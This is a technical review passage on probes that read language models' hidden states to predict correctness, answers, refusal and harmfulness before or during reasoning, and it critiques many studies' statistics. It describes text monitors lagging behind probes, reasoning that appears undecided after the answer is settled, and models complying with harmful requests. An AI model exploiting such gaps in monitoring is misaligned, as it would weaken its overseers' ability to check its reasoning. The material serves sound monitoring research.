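For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, probes used the model's internal state at the end of each paragraph to predict whether the next intermediate answer would be correct. Their accuracy rose from about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning to about 69% at the halfway mark and 74% at the 95% mark, then peaked at 79% close to the answer. It rose fastest in the first and last tenths.

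The rise before the 95% mark suggests that the reasoning itself adds something, but every piece after the first starts with an earlier answer already in the text. If the model has just arrived at 12 and is double-checking, its next answer will probably be 12 again, so a probe at the start of the second piece can do well by checking the 12 already written. The label also concerns the next intermediate answer, which the model may later abandon. Zhang and colleagues have no baseline for the difficulty of the problem, so the results don't show how much of the 65% accuracy near the start of a piece could have been achieved from the prompt alone.

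A strong model's intermediate answers are mostly correct, so AUROC is more informative here than raw accuracy. For this model on MATH, the AUROC was 0.84 at the end of a piece of reasoning.

A side experiment may help explain why Afzal and colleagues found so little improvement. Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on complete responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Afzal and colleagues used. It did much worse than the probe on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained further on long reasoning traces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this training strengthens the information about correctness in the hidden states. If so, a flat accuracy curve for an ordinary instruction-tuned model may be weak evidence about reasoning models.

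### When short responses drop out

David's readings on Qwen3-8B, taken from 4 to 512 generated tokens, seem to show a different pattern, in which the score is high almost immediately and declines later. Both the high score and the decline depend heavily on which problems are in the sample.

As the previous section noted, the AUROC after four tokens was 0.84 overall but only 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half. David's success rates allow a rough estimate of how much comparisons between the halves raise the overall score. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so 59% of all pairs of one success and one failure match an easy success with a hard failure. A score that only separated easy problems from hard ones would rank those pairs correctly, get the 5% that match a hard success with an easy failure wrong, and tie on the other 36%. Its AUROC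 would be 0.59 plus half of 0.36, or 0.77, which is about four-fifths of the distance from chance of 0.5 to the probe's 0.84.

The decline comes from the same effect in reverse. A finished response has no states at later tokens, so the sample shrinks from 1,500 responses at token 4 to 566 at token 512. Short responses mostly belong to easy problems, so the remaining comparisons are increasingly between hard problems. If only hard problems remained, a probe as good as the one at token 4 would score 0.72 instead of 0.84, even though the states had lost no information. David gives essentially this explanation for the decline. Using the same responses at every position, as Bulut did up to token 128, avoids the problem.

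Within each half, the AUROC rose between tokens 4 and 32, from 0.77 to 0.84 on easy problems and from 0.72 to 0.76 on hard ones. This could be a real gain from reasoning, but the 0.07 change on easy problems could easily be chance, because David tested on a fifth of the data, which included only about 150 easy problems and about 22 failures among them.

Even a solid rise over those tokens wouldn't measure what generation adds to the prompt, because David's earliest reading already averages the states of four generated tokens. Measuring that gain requires comparing the later score with the score at the last prompt token, which is missing. The missing score may well have been about as high as the later one, since Lugoloobi and colleagues' pre-generation probe had an AUROC of 0.837 on MATH for a different Qwen model.

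David's 512-token limit probably caused unfinished solutions to be counted as wrong, because it is very low for this model. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B averaged roughly 2,600 to 2,900 reasoning tokens on math problems with numeric answers, more than five times David's limit. However, the problems and settings in that paper differ from David's, and most of David's responses did finish within the limit. David also reports that the labels lean toward "incorrect" after 256 tokens and attributes this to difficulty, but a grader that marked unfinished responses wrong would produce the same pattern. David doesn't state how the grader treated these responses, so we don't know how many labels are false.

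### Predicting success without having the answer

A probe may detect that a model will succeed before the model's states contain anything like the answer, just as a teacher can often predict which students will solve an equation without solving it herself. Predicting success early is therefore weak evidence that the remaining reasoning is unnecessary.

Afzal and colleagues suggest that hidden states early in the response might contain the final answer as well as information about its correctness. They compared hidden states at different points in the response using SVCCA, which measures how similar two sets of vectors are after the best linear alignment. For Llama, early states resembled the final ones more closely on Olympiad and Cn-k12 than on AQuA.

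They tested this by interrupting Llama on 100 problems from each set and telling it to stop computing and answer in two or three words. On Olympiad, the interrupted answer matched the eventual one for 21 problems at the 30% mark and 28 at the halfway mark. Yet the probe's predictions of success before the first token were most accurate on Olympiad, at 76.4%. For this model and problem set, the probe could predict success long before the model could produce the answer on demand.

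The interruption caused some of the mismatches. At the 99% mark, the forced answer matched on only 57 Olympiad problems, compared with 88 on Cn-k12. The model had nearly finished by then, so it apparently either handled the instruction badly or had no settled answer when it hit the token limit. The match counts at earlier points may therefore understate how often the answer was available.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) reports a similar result on grade-school math. Qwen2.5-3B wrote solutions to 200 GSM8K problems, and Garcia cut each solution off after every reasoning step and asked the model for the answer. (Garcia calls this a probe, but it uses the model's output rather than its hidden states.) Accuracy was 1.5% with no reasoning, 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% for complete solutions. Of the problems the model eventually got right, only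 3.5% were right after the first step, and the figure for the 7B model was 4.1%. These last two percentages each represent about four problems, but even the upper ends of their 95% intervals are only 8.8% and 10%.

The 7B model's final accuracy was 49%, lower than the smaller model's, so problems with prompting or answer extraction may have affected the results. Garcia also ran a test that doesn't depend on the model's own solutions, supplying growing portions of a correct solution instead. Accuracy rose from 5% after one step to 77% after four and 99% with the whole solution. Still, success on GSM8K is fairly predictable from the prompt, since Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes reached AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.78 on it with related models.

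The title of *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* suggests the opposite conclusion. Datta and colleagues also force early answers. After each sentence of reasoning, they close the thinking block and supply the start of the answer, such as an opening bracket, for the model to complete. They also do this before the first sentence, which shows what the model would answer without reasoning. The table gives ranges over six model settings.

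| Task | Forced answer never changed | Reasoning tokens written after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 87.3–99.0% | 23.6–53.1% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5–88.4% | 15.5–64.7% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50.3–67.9% | 35.4–47.0% |
| Numeric math problems | 8.0–31.2% | 25.4–50.5% |

Their main finding is that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of queries, but this figure depends on the mix of tasks. The model's forced answer changed at least once on 81% of the numeric problems and on 2% of the tool choices. Skipping the reasoning lowered its accuracy by about 60 percentage points on numeric problems and 15 on multiple choice. So for math, Datta and colleagues and Garcia broadly agree that the answer is rarely available at the start.

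Datta and colleagues' figures for math are still higher than Garcia's 4%. They used only problems with single-token answers, which are easier to produce without working through the problem. They also count answers that stay the same from start to finish even when they are wrong, whereas Garcia counts only answers that end up correct. Whether an answer will change matters for stopping the model early, while whether it will be right matters for catching errors.

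When the answer did change on numeric problems, a quarter to half of the reasoning came after the last change. This supports the view that reasoning models work out the answer partway through and then keep writing, a weaker claim than the title makes. Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect that point by predicting whether the current forced answer would match the final one. On numeric problems, stopping Qwen3-4B when the probe was confident saved 836 tokens per problem and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Stopping at random saved 952 tokens and lowered accuracy by 21.8 points. The accuracy figures differ by multiples of about 1.28 points, which implies a test set of only 78 problems, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

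### Easy questions and hard ones

How early a probe can predict a model's answer also depends on how hard the question is for the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict which option DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B would choose, correct or not, on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall of facts, while GPQA-Diamond asks graduate-level science questions that take several steps.

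On MMLU-Redux, the probes were highly accurate from the beginning of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, they started near chance and improved gradually. Forcing the model to answer gave the same pattern. Boppana and colleagues also had another language model read the reasoning so far and report whether it pointed to an answer. On MMLU-Redux, this monitor lagged well behind the probes, so the text looked undecided long after the probes could predict the choice. For DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond, the monitor and the probes improved at almost the same rate.

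DeepSeek-R1 gets most MMLU-Redux questions right, so a probe could achieve high early accuracy by recognizing the correct option, much as Kirin's option probe did, rather than detecting a decision. The agreement with forced answers reduces this concern because it shows that the model itself could usually produce the answer at that point.

Linear probes on a single token stayed near chance across layers and positions, while the successful probes used attention pooling over the whole prefix. A low score at one later token, like those Bulut reports, may therefore mean that the information is elsewhere in the prefix.

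How easy a question is also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy stayed flat for much of the reasoning and rose late. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters yes-or-no questions. They read each model's state only at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Like Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, they built each probe from the difference between two average states, one for responses that ended in "yes" and one for those that ended in "no". The table shows their results averaged over the five models.

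| Task | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) | AUROC for the final answer | Range of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this social behavior acceptable? | −0.2 | 0.996 | 0.993–0.998 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 1.2 | 0.996 | 0.988–1.000 |
| Is this sports statement plausible? | 9.4 | 0.910 | 0.808–0.961 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 9.7 | 0.748 | 0.688–0.878 |

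Cox and colleagues conclude that the answer is harder to predict on tasks where reasoning helps more. This roughly holds across tasks, although sports and logic benefit about equally from reasoning and have very different AUROCs. It doesn't hold across models within the logic task, where Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, with accuracy rising from 65.4% to 89.6%, and also had the most predictable answers, with an AUROC of 0.878. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had an AUROC of 0.688. One possible reason is that the models sampled at temperature 0.7, which limits how well any probe that reads only the prompt can predict the answers of a model that is partly guessing.

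A probe can predict almost perfectly which answer a model will reach by reasoning, even when the model would often give a different answer if it had to respond immediately. For Qwen 2.5 7B on anachronisms, the probe's AUROC rounds to 1.000, yet accuracy was 75.2% without reasoning and 87.0% with it. The two conditions used slightly different prompts, which may account for part of the gap.

Cox and colleagues also tested whether the probe's direction influences the answer. Adding it to the model's states during generation flipped answers more often than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. They added it at every generated token, so the result shows that the direction influences the answer while the model reasons, but not that the state before the reasoning had already fixed the answer. In another experiment, they took anachronism questions that a model had answered correctly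 and replaced its reasoning with a version containing a mistake. Every model changed its answer more than half the time, which suggests that the answer had not been fixed before the reasoning.

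## Is refusal settled before the first token?

Refusal should be easier to predict from the prompt than the answer to a hard math problem. A chat model that responds without reasoning first usually shows within its first few words whether it is refusing, and the last prompt token comes right before those words. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens about a request before it responds. If that text often changes whether the model refuses, a probe should be much more accurate after the reasoning than before it.

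### A probe at the start of the reasoning

Ri and colleagues tested the open reasoning models Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning (14 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-20B. Their harmful pool has 2,500 prompts, 2,000 from WildJailbreak and 500 from FORTRESS, a benchmark of national-security and public-safety risks. The benign pool for the probe has 6,750 prompts from five collections, most of which are harmless requests that sound dangerous. They avoided standard harmful benchmarks such as AdvBench because these models refuse at least 88% of the requests in them, which leaves little variation to predict.

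Each model wrote one response per prompt at its recommended sampling settings. Four safety classifiers labeled each response using only the final answer, not the reasoning, and a tie counted as compliance.

The probe is a logistic regression on the final-layer state of the first thinking token, compressed to 100 directions. Ri and colleagues tested it with five-fold cross-validation. Within each pool, the AUROC ranged from 0.840 to 0.948 across models. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.3% to 87.8%, so the abstract's figure of about 88% is the top of the range. The abstract of their ICML 2026 version gives a figure of about 90%.

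The table gives AUROCs for the two pools combined. The refusal and compliance rates come from the 2,500 harmful prompts and a smaller benign pool of 2,885.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Refused benign requests | AUROC from the hidden state | AUROC from the first token's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.971 | 0.499 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 0.949 | 0.500 |
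| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.939 | 0.601 |

These headline readings were taken one token into generation, but that probably matters little for Olmo. Its text control scored exactly 0.500 with no measurable spread, presumably because nearly every trace began with the same token. Such a token carries almost no information about the particular response, so the probe is in effect predicting from the prompt.

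Ri and colleagues trained separate probes at 20 points along the prompt and found the sharp rise in signal near its end that the first section mentioned. Some of that rise is unavoidable, since earlier states don't cover the whole request. But its sharpness suggests that the model combines the relevant information near the end of the prompt, before it generates anything. The paper gives no exact AUROC for the last prompt token, so we don't know how much the first generated token improves the prediction.

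### What the wording of the prompt could explain

The control in the table shows that the first word of the reasoning doesn't predict the outcome. It doesn't test whether a text classifier given the whole prompt would predict the outcome as well as the probe does.

When each pool is scored separately, the probe can't do well just by telling harmful prompts from benign ones. However, each pool still combines collections with different refusal rates. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58.1% of the benign prompts from OR-Bench, 42.9% from FalseReject and 3.0% from CoCoNot. Given these rates, a score based only on a prompt's collection would have an AUROC of about 0.67 on the benign prompts. The probe does much better than that, but 0.67 is a more suitable baseline for it than 0.5.

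Kazei ran the missing control for another kind of refusal, in which Qwen3-1.7B declines a question it can't answer instead of making something up. The probe beat a classifier using weighted counts of the prompt's words by 7.4 percentage points overall, and by 9.6 points on questions about events after the model's training data ends, where all the refusals occurred. Both gaps were about four times the spread between cross-validation folds, and well above the small gain Kazei found for correctness. So the hidden state can contain information about an upcoming refusal that simple text features miss, but this experiment doesn't show that for harmful requests, where a probe might mostly detect the harm in the request.

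*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep a chat model's greedy refusals when sampling at high temperature. The basic system generates a few greedy tokens, checks whether they look like the start of a refusal, and discards them if not. A faster version first uses a pre-generation probe, a logistic regression applied to the last prompt token, to estimate whether greedy decoding would refuse. It generates the test tokens only if the estimate is uncertain.

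They set the probe's lower threshold so that at most 0.5% of the refusals in a calibration set would skip the check. Across seven models, the faster version added at most 0.5% to the median response time for prompts the model would answer, compared with 2.2% to 4.3% for the basic system. The prompt state was apparently enough to clear most of those prompts. As with Ashok and May's probes, though, the system relies on generation when the prompt state is ambiguous.

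### Continuation variance

High predictability at the first token doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning has no effect. To measure that effect, Ri and colleagues sampled eight reasoning traces per prompt and cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length. From each of these prefixes they sampled eight final answers. If $q$ is the share of those answers that refuse, then

$$\text{continuation variance} = \mathbb{E}[4q(1-q)],$$

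where the average runs over prefixes. The factor of 4 makes the maximum 1, which occurs at $q=0.5$, when the outcome is a coin flip. At $q=0.95$ the value is $4\times0.95\times0.05=0.19$, and at $q=1$ it is 0.

For all four models, continuation variance was already below 0.2 after 20% of the reasoning, and it fell further with longer prefixes. An average of 0.2 could mean that each prefix led to one outcome about 95% of the time, or that four fifths of the prefixes fixed the outcome completely and the rest left it at a coin flip. The difference matters for a monitor, because in the second case it could identify the uncertain prefixes and wait.

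Estimating $q$ from only eight answers makes the variance look slightly too small. A fair coin would score 0.875 on average instead of 1, so an observed 0.2 corresponds to a true value of about 0.23. Even with this correction, the outcome is fairly stable from these prefixes.

But stability from a prefix is different from stability from the prompt. Suppose that half of a prompt's traces always lead to refusal and the other half always lead to compliance. Then $q$ is 0 or 1 for every prefix, and the continuation variance is zero. Given only the prompt, however, the refusal rate $p_0$ is 0.5, and the outcome couldn't be less certain. Multiplied by 4, the earlier identity for the Brier score relates the two quantities:

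$$4p_0(1-p_0) = \mathbb{E}[4q(1-q)] + 4\,\mathrm{Var}(q),$$

where the averages are over traces from one prompt. The last term measures how much the traces differ from one another. Ri and colleagues report the first term on the right but not the second, so the low values after 20% of the reasoning can't show that the prompt had already settled the outcome.

Another limitation is that the model apparently had to answer straight from the shortened trace instead of finishing its reasoning. If all eight answers complied at the 20% mark and all eight refused at the end, the variance would be zero at both points even though the outcome had reversed. Some answers probably did change, because most of the models tended to comply more as the researchers allowed more of the reasoning. Low continuation variance therefore gives limited support to the paper's claim that the outcome rarely changes after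 the first fifth of the reasoning.

### Different traces, different outcomes

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) measured how much outcomes vary between traces, using 1,946 prompts that included clearly harmful and borderline requests. Two of their four models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, also appear in Ri and colleagues' study. The other two were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

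For each prompt, the researchers sampled five complete reasoning traces at temperature 0.6, then sampled five final answers from each trace. An automatic grader scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). They compared the standard deviation of the scores across all 25 answers with the standard deviation among answers from the same trace.

Fixing the reasoning trace substantially reduced the variation for all four models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the answer was nearly determined once the reasoning was complete. Every model also had prompts on which different traces led to opposite outcomes but answers from the same trace agreed. On these prompts, fixing the trace reduced the standard deviation from nearly 0.5 to nearly 0. Sample size explains little of this drop, since the average standard deviation for a fair coin would fall only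 from about 0.49 with 25 flips to 0.43 with five.

On those prompts, the outcome was not settled before the reasoning began. Many other prompts led to refusal every time. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model might still make its decision during the reasoning on such prompts and reach the same one each time. Either way, the prompt is enough to predict the refusal.

The researchers then looked for when the outcome became stable. They took 32 prompts per model with high variation across traces and almost none within a trace. After each sentence of the reasoning, they had the model finish the reasoning and answer ten times. This tests stability better than having the model answer from a shortened trace, because later reasoning can still change the result.

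For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation dropped sharply near the start, often after the first sentence. Opening sentences that meant almost the same thing could lead to consistently different outcomes. For GPT-OSS-20B, the variation declined gradually over the trace. Reading the first few sentences might therefore make a probe much more accurate on borderline prompts for the DeepSeek model, while a probe for GPT-OSS-20B would need to read more of the trace.

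Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger model's reasoning traces. The two models also differ in size and safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

The gradual decline for GPT-OSS-20B is compatible with the low continuation variance that Ri and colleagues found for the same model. They averaged over all prompts, most of which may be stable from the start, while Yamaguchi and colleagues picked prompts where the outcome depends on the trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues' method also lets the model keep reasoning.

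### Why refusals and compliances look alike midway

The hidden states seem at first to suggest that the decision disappears during reasoning and then comes back. Ri and colleagues measured how far apart the states of traces ending in refusal and traces ending in compliance were at 100 evenly spaced points. Their measure, a version of the Fisher discriminant ratio, is

$$J = \frac{\lVert \mu_R - \mu_C \rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_W},$$

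where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_C$ are the average states for refusals and compliances. The denominator adds up the variance within the two groups over all dimensions. $J$ was high at the first thinking token, fell through the middle of the trace and rose again toward the end. Five additional models showed the same pattern, including the larger Qwen3-32B.

$J$ can fall without any loss of information about refusal. In an invented example, the two groups' averages differ by 4 along one direction, and each group has a variance of 1 in that direction. If the states vary in no other way, $J=16/2=8$. If they also vary by the same amount in 99 unrelated directions, $J$ falls to $16/200=0.08$, but a linear probe that ignores those directions can separate the groups as well as before.

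Something similar probably happens during reasoning. In the middle of a trace, one model may be defining a term while another is listing possible uses, and the final-layer state has to support predicting the next word. This adds variation unrelated to refusal. Near the end, the traces return to the question of how to answer, which would separate the groups again.

As with Bulut's later readings, the information may also be present elsewhere in the prefix when the latest state doesn't show it. The continuation results support this, since answers sampled from the same prefix mostly agreed in the part of the trace where $J$ was low.

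The recovery at the end could happen even if some models don't return to their initial leaning. Ri and colleagues describe earlier work by Yin and colleagues, who found that refusal scores in some poorly aligned reasoning models stayed high for most of the trace and then fell just before the answer. If the scores fall only in traces that end in compliance, they separate from the scores in traces that end in refusal, and $J$ rises as those models switch from refusal to compliance.

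### What thinking and safety training change

Ri and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more directly by generating 32 answers per prompt with thinking and 32 without, then comparing the majority labels. The majority label was the same with and without thinking for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and pool.

Some of those changes are probably noise, since a prompt with a true refusal rate of 50% in both settings would change its majority label about half the time by chance. But noise can't explain why the changes mostly went in one direction for each model. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with thinking on, for harmful and benign requests alike, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. No model consistently improved on both pools. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point had little further effect.

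An early probe can still be accurate despite these changes. If thinking reliably turns refusals into answers on a certain kind of request, a probe trained on responses with thinking can learn to predict that the model will answer. The same pattern appeared with Cox and colleagues' anachronism questions. An early probe score therefore can't show whether the reasoning was necessary.

The reasoning text is a poor indicator of when the outcome changes. In another experiment, Ri and colleagues had three large language models label each sentence in a reasoning trace as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. To test whether a switch affected the outcome, the researchers sampled 100 final answers from just before it and 100 from just after.

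The refusal rate did not change significantly at 71% to 92% of the switches. About three quarters of all switches happened when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome. So a trace can seem to go back and forth and still have a very predictable outcome. When a switch did have a significant effect, it was in the direction the text implied 87% to 98% of the time, so these sentences do occasionally matter. With 100 answers on each side of a switch, small effects would often go undetected.

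How well refusal can be predicted early also depends on how the model was trained. Ri and colleagues applied several published safety-training methods to the four models and repeated the first-token test. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which train a model on reasoning traces from an outside source, lowered the AUROC by about 0.11 on average. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which use the model's own outputs, left it roughly unchanged.

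ThinkSafe still cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9% and raised its refusals of benign ones from 6.0% to 44.6%. Training can therefore make a model refuse far more often without making its refusals harder to predict.

The drop after STAR-1 and SafeKey has at least two possible explanations. Training might have left more prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, which would lower the best score any probe could get from the prompt alone. Or the outcome might depend on the prompt as much as before, but in a way that is harder to detect with a linear probe on this state. Telling these explanations apart would require sampling several responses to each prompt before and after training.

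### Sampling temperature

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 direct harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. A language model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the five labels were not all the same.

| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-8B |
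|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 4.9 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 11.3 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 12.6 | 18.4 |

The average share of prompts with at least one unusual response out of five rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. This measure is sensitive to rare responses. For Llama, a single response at temperature 1 still matched the most common label 90.3% of the time, compared with 98.7% under greedy decoding.

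The changes at temperature 0 have two sources. Small numerical differences in GPU calculations can alter the output even without sampling, and Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of the prompts. The judge also labeled identical responses differently for nine of those 154 prompts. Both effects limit how well any probe can match the labels.

Partial answers account for many of the other changes. Across the 20 combinations of temperature and seed, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label. That fell to 11.4% when partial answers counted as refusals and to 17.8% when they counted as compliance. Behavior would therefore appear more stable in a study with only two labels, by an amount that depends on how partial answers are labeled.

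The Qwen3-8B column deserves less weight. By default, this model generates reasoning before its answer, and Larsen capped responses at 512 tokens, so many of them may have ended before the answer. That might explain the model's 92.5% refusal rate. The rate is hard to reconcile with Ri and colleagues' finding that the model complied with 57.2% of the requests in HarmBench, because 44% of Larsen's prompts came from HarmBench.

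Howard and colleagues sampled at temperatures up to 2, using methods that cut off very unlikely tokens to keep the text coherent. They collected prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding and drew ten samples for each. On average, 91.9% of the samples were still coherent refusals, ranging from 84% to 98% across models and datasets.

A minority of prompts seem to account for most of the remaining 8%, and refusal seems very stable on the rest. If every prompt had the same 8% chance of a different outcome, about 57% of prompts would have a different outcome at least once in ten samples. Depending on the model, only 14.5% to 38.2% produced a coherent response that wasn't a refusal. The comparison is rough because some of the 8% were incoherent responses.

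### Clear and borderline requests

Larsen's results by topic give an idea of which requests belong to that minority. For each prompt, Larsen calculated the share of the 20 responses that had the most common label. This share averaged 0.990 for 15 requests about self-harm and 0.568 for 112 requests involving copyrighted text. By Larsen's threshold of 0.8, 89.3% of the copyright requests were unstable and none of the self-harm requests were. The topics were assigned by keyword matching, and the self-harm group is small, but the difference is very large.

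For clear requests, such as those about self-harm, the prompt nearly settles whether the model refuses. Resampling rarely changes the outcome, so a good pre-generation probe could predict nearly every response, and reading the reasoning could add little. For the copyright requests, the same prompt leads to different labels, so even a probe that captured everything relevant in the prompt would often predict the wrong one.

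A request is clear in this sense when the model responds to it consistently, whether or not the harm is obvious. A plainly dangerous request that the model always answers is as predictable as one it always refuses. In Ri and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B complied with harmful WildJailbreak requests 85.7% of the time. The same request can be clear for one model and borderline for another, and safety training can change which it is.

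On borderline requests, refusal or compliance becomes settled during generation, at a point that varies by model. In tests by Yamaguchi and colleagues, this happened near the first sentence for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and much later for GPT-OSS-20B. They chose prompts with unstable outcomes, so we can't tell from these tests how common such requests are in ordinary use.

Ri and colleagues report within-pool AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.95 on a mix of clear and borderline prompts, with one response per prompt. The AUROCs could fall short of 1 because the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with the same prompt, or because the probe misses information in the prompt. Ri and colleagues also generated 32 answers per prompt with thinking on, which would help separate these explanations. Ranking prompts by their refusal rate in those answers would estimate the highest AUROC any prompt-only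 probe could reach. Scoring a last-prompt-token probe on the same prompts would show how close it comes to that limit.

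## Is harmfulness better read from the prompt or from the response?

When a model refuses a harmful request, its response isn't harmful. A probe that gives such an exchange a high score is right about the request but wrong about the response, whose harmfulness also depends on whether the model complies and whether its answer would help someone do harm.

Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests (the numbers are invented). The model refuses 70 of the harmful ones, gives harmful help on the other 30, and answers all the harmless ones safely. A probe that recognizes harmful requests perfectly has an AUROC of 1 for request harmfulness, but only 0.79 for response harmfulness, because it can't separate the 70 refused requests from the 30 answered ones. A probe that predicts refusal perfectly has a decent AUROC of 0.85 for request harmfulness. Its AUROC for response harmfulness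 is 0.29, well below chance, because the responses it scores highest are safe refusals.

Detecting harmful requests before generation and detecting harmful responses afterward are different tasks, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on the first and another with 0.85 on the second would not show that harmfulness is better read from the prompt. To predict a harmful response from the prompt, a probe has to recognize that the request is harmful and predict that the model will comply. The limit on prompt-only predictions applies to predicting compliance.

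*ForeSight* (2026) sets up the response task properly. The model writes a complete response, an external evaluator labels it as harmful or not, and a predictor tries to recover that label from hidden states after the first generated token. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) shows how easily the harmfulness of a prompt can be confused with that of the response. It says its pre-generation probe outputs the probability that an input will elicit a harmful response, but it trains the probe on samples labeled harmful or benign and says the probe detects "harmful intent". If those labels describe the requests, the probe estimates the probability that a request is harmful, which will be too high as a forecast of a harmful response whenever the model refuses.

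### A judgment of the request or a plan to refuse

Even a probe that reads only the prompt and targets only the request can end up tracking the model's behavior. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) argued that the two kinds of information sit at different tokens, with harmfulness at the last instruction token and refusal at the last template token. It used the first of these to build a monitor called Latent Guard, which was meant to catch harmful requests even when the model complies with them. At each layer $\ell$, Latent Guard compares the prompt's state $h_\ell$ with the average state for harmful requests, $\mu_\ell^+$, and for harmless ones, $\mu_\ell^-$. Its score is

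$$s = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\big[\cos(h_\ell,\mu_\ell^+)-\cos(h_\ell,\mu_\ell^-)\big].$$

Mishra and colleagues tested this idea on 15 instruction-tuned models with 38 classifiers, each applied to hidden states at one of the two positions. The classifiers included Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and directions built to detect refusal.

The difficulty is that models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a score that follows either property will look good on ordinary data. Mishra and colleagues therefore looked at prompts on which models disagree. For models $A$ and $B$, they took only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which $A$'s score predicts $A$'s refusals on those prompts, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for $B$. Their statistic is

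$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB}+\pi_{BA}-1.$$

If both scores measured only how harmful a prompt looks, they would rank the prompts in the same order. Because $B$ answered every prompt that $A$ refused, an ordering that predicts $A$'s refusals with an AUROC of 0.7 would predict $B$'s with 0.3, and $\Pi$ would be zero. $\Pi$ is positive when each model's score follows that model's own decision.

On 1,048 prompts, Latent Guard had a median $\Pi$ of 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token. By comparison, the probability that the model's first word is a typical refusal opener, which directly measures whether the model is about to refuse, scored 0.45. So the earlier reading is mostly a judgment of the request that different models share, while the later one depends a good deal on what the particular model is about to do. The test can't rule out that the earlier reading also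 contains a tendency to refuse that all the models share.

One harmless prompt asks for four synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in the opening paragraph of an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard wrongly flagged the prompt as harmful at the instruction token but not at the template token. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and Latent Guard wrongly flagged the prompt only at the template token, matching the model's mistaken refusal.

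### Why the later reading catches more

Mishra and colleagues then measured how well each reader detects harm in 2,248 reworded requests that look more or less harmful than they are. Some are harmful requests phrased in slang or given a respectable-sounding justification, and others are harmless requests that contain alarming words. The models refused a median of 4.5% of the harmless prompts. To compare detectors fairly, the researchers set each threshold so that the detector flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

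| Detector | What it reads | AUROC for request harmfulness | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | The reply | – | 32% |
| Latent Guard | Last instruction token | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard | Last template token | 0.78 | 44% |
| Linear probe, 2,000 examples per class | Last instruction token | 0.81 | 32% |
| Neural network on sentence embeddings | Text of the prompt | 0.81 | 35% |
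| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | Text of the prompt | 0.81 | 40% |

The gap between 44% and 32% overstates the usual improvement because it is the difference between two medians. When the gain is calculated for each model separately, the median is 7.4 points. Still, the later reading was clearly better than the model's refusals in 12 models and clearly worse in none.

The linear probe at the instruction token has a slightly higher AUROC than Latent Guard at the template token, but it catches far fewer harmful prompts at the low false-alarm rate a monitor would need. It also does no better than a classifier given the same training examples as text, so there's little sign that the hidden state at that token contains a judgment of harm beyond what can be inferred from the prompt's wording.

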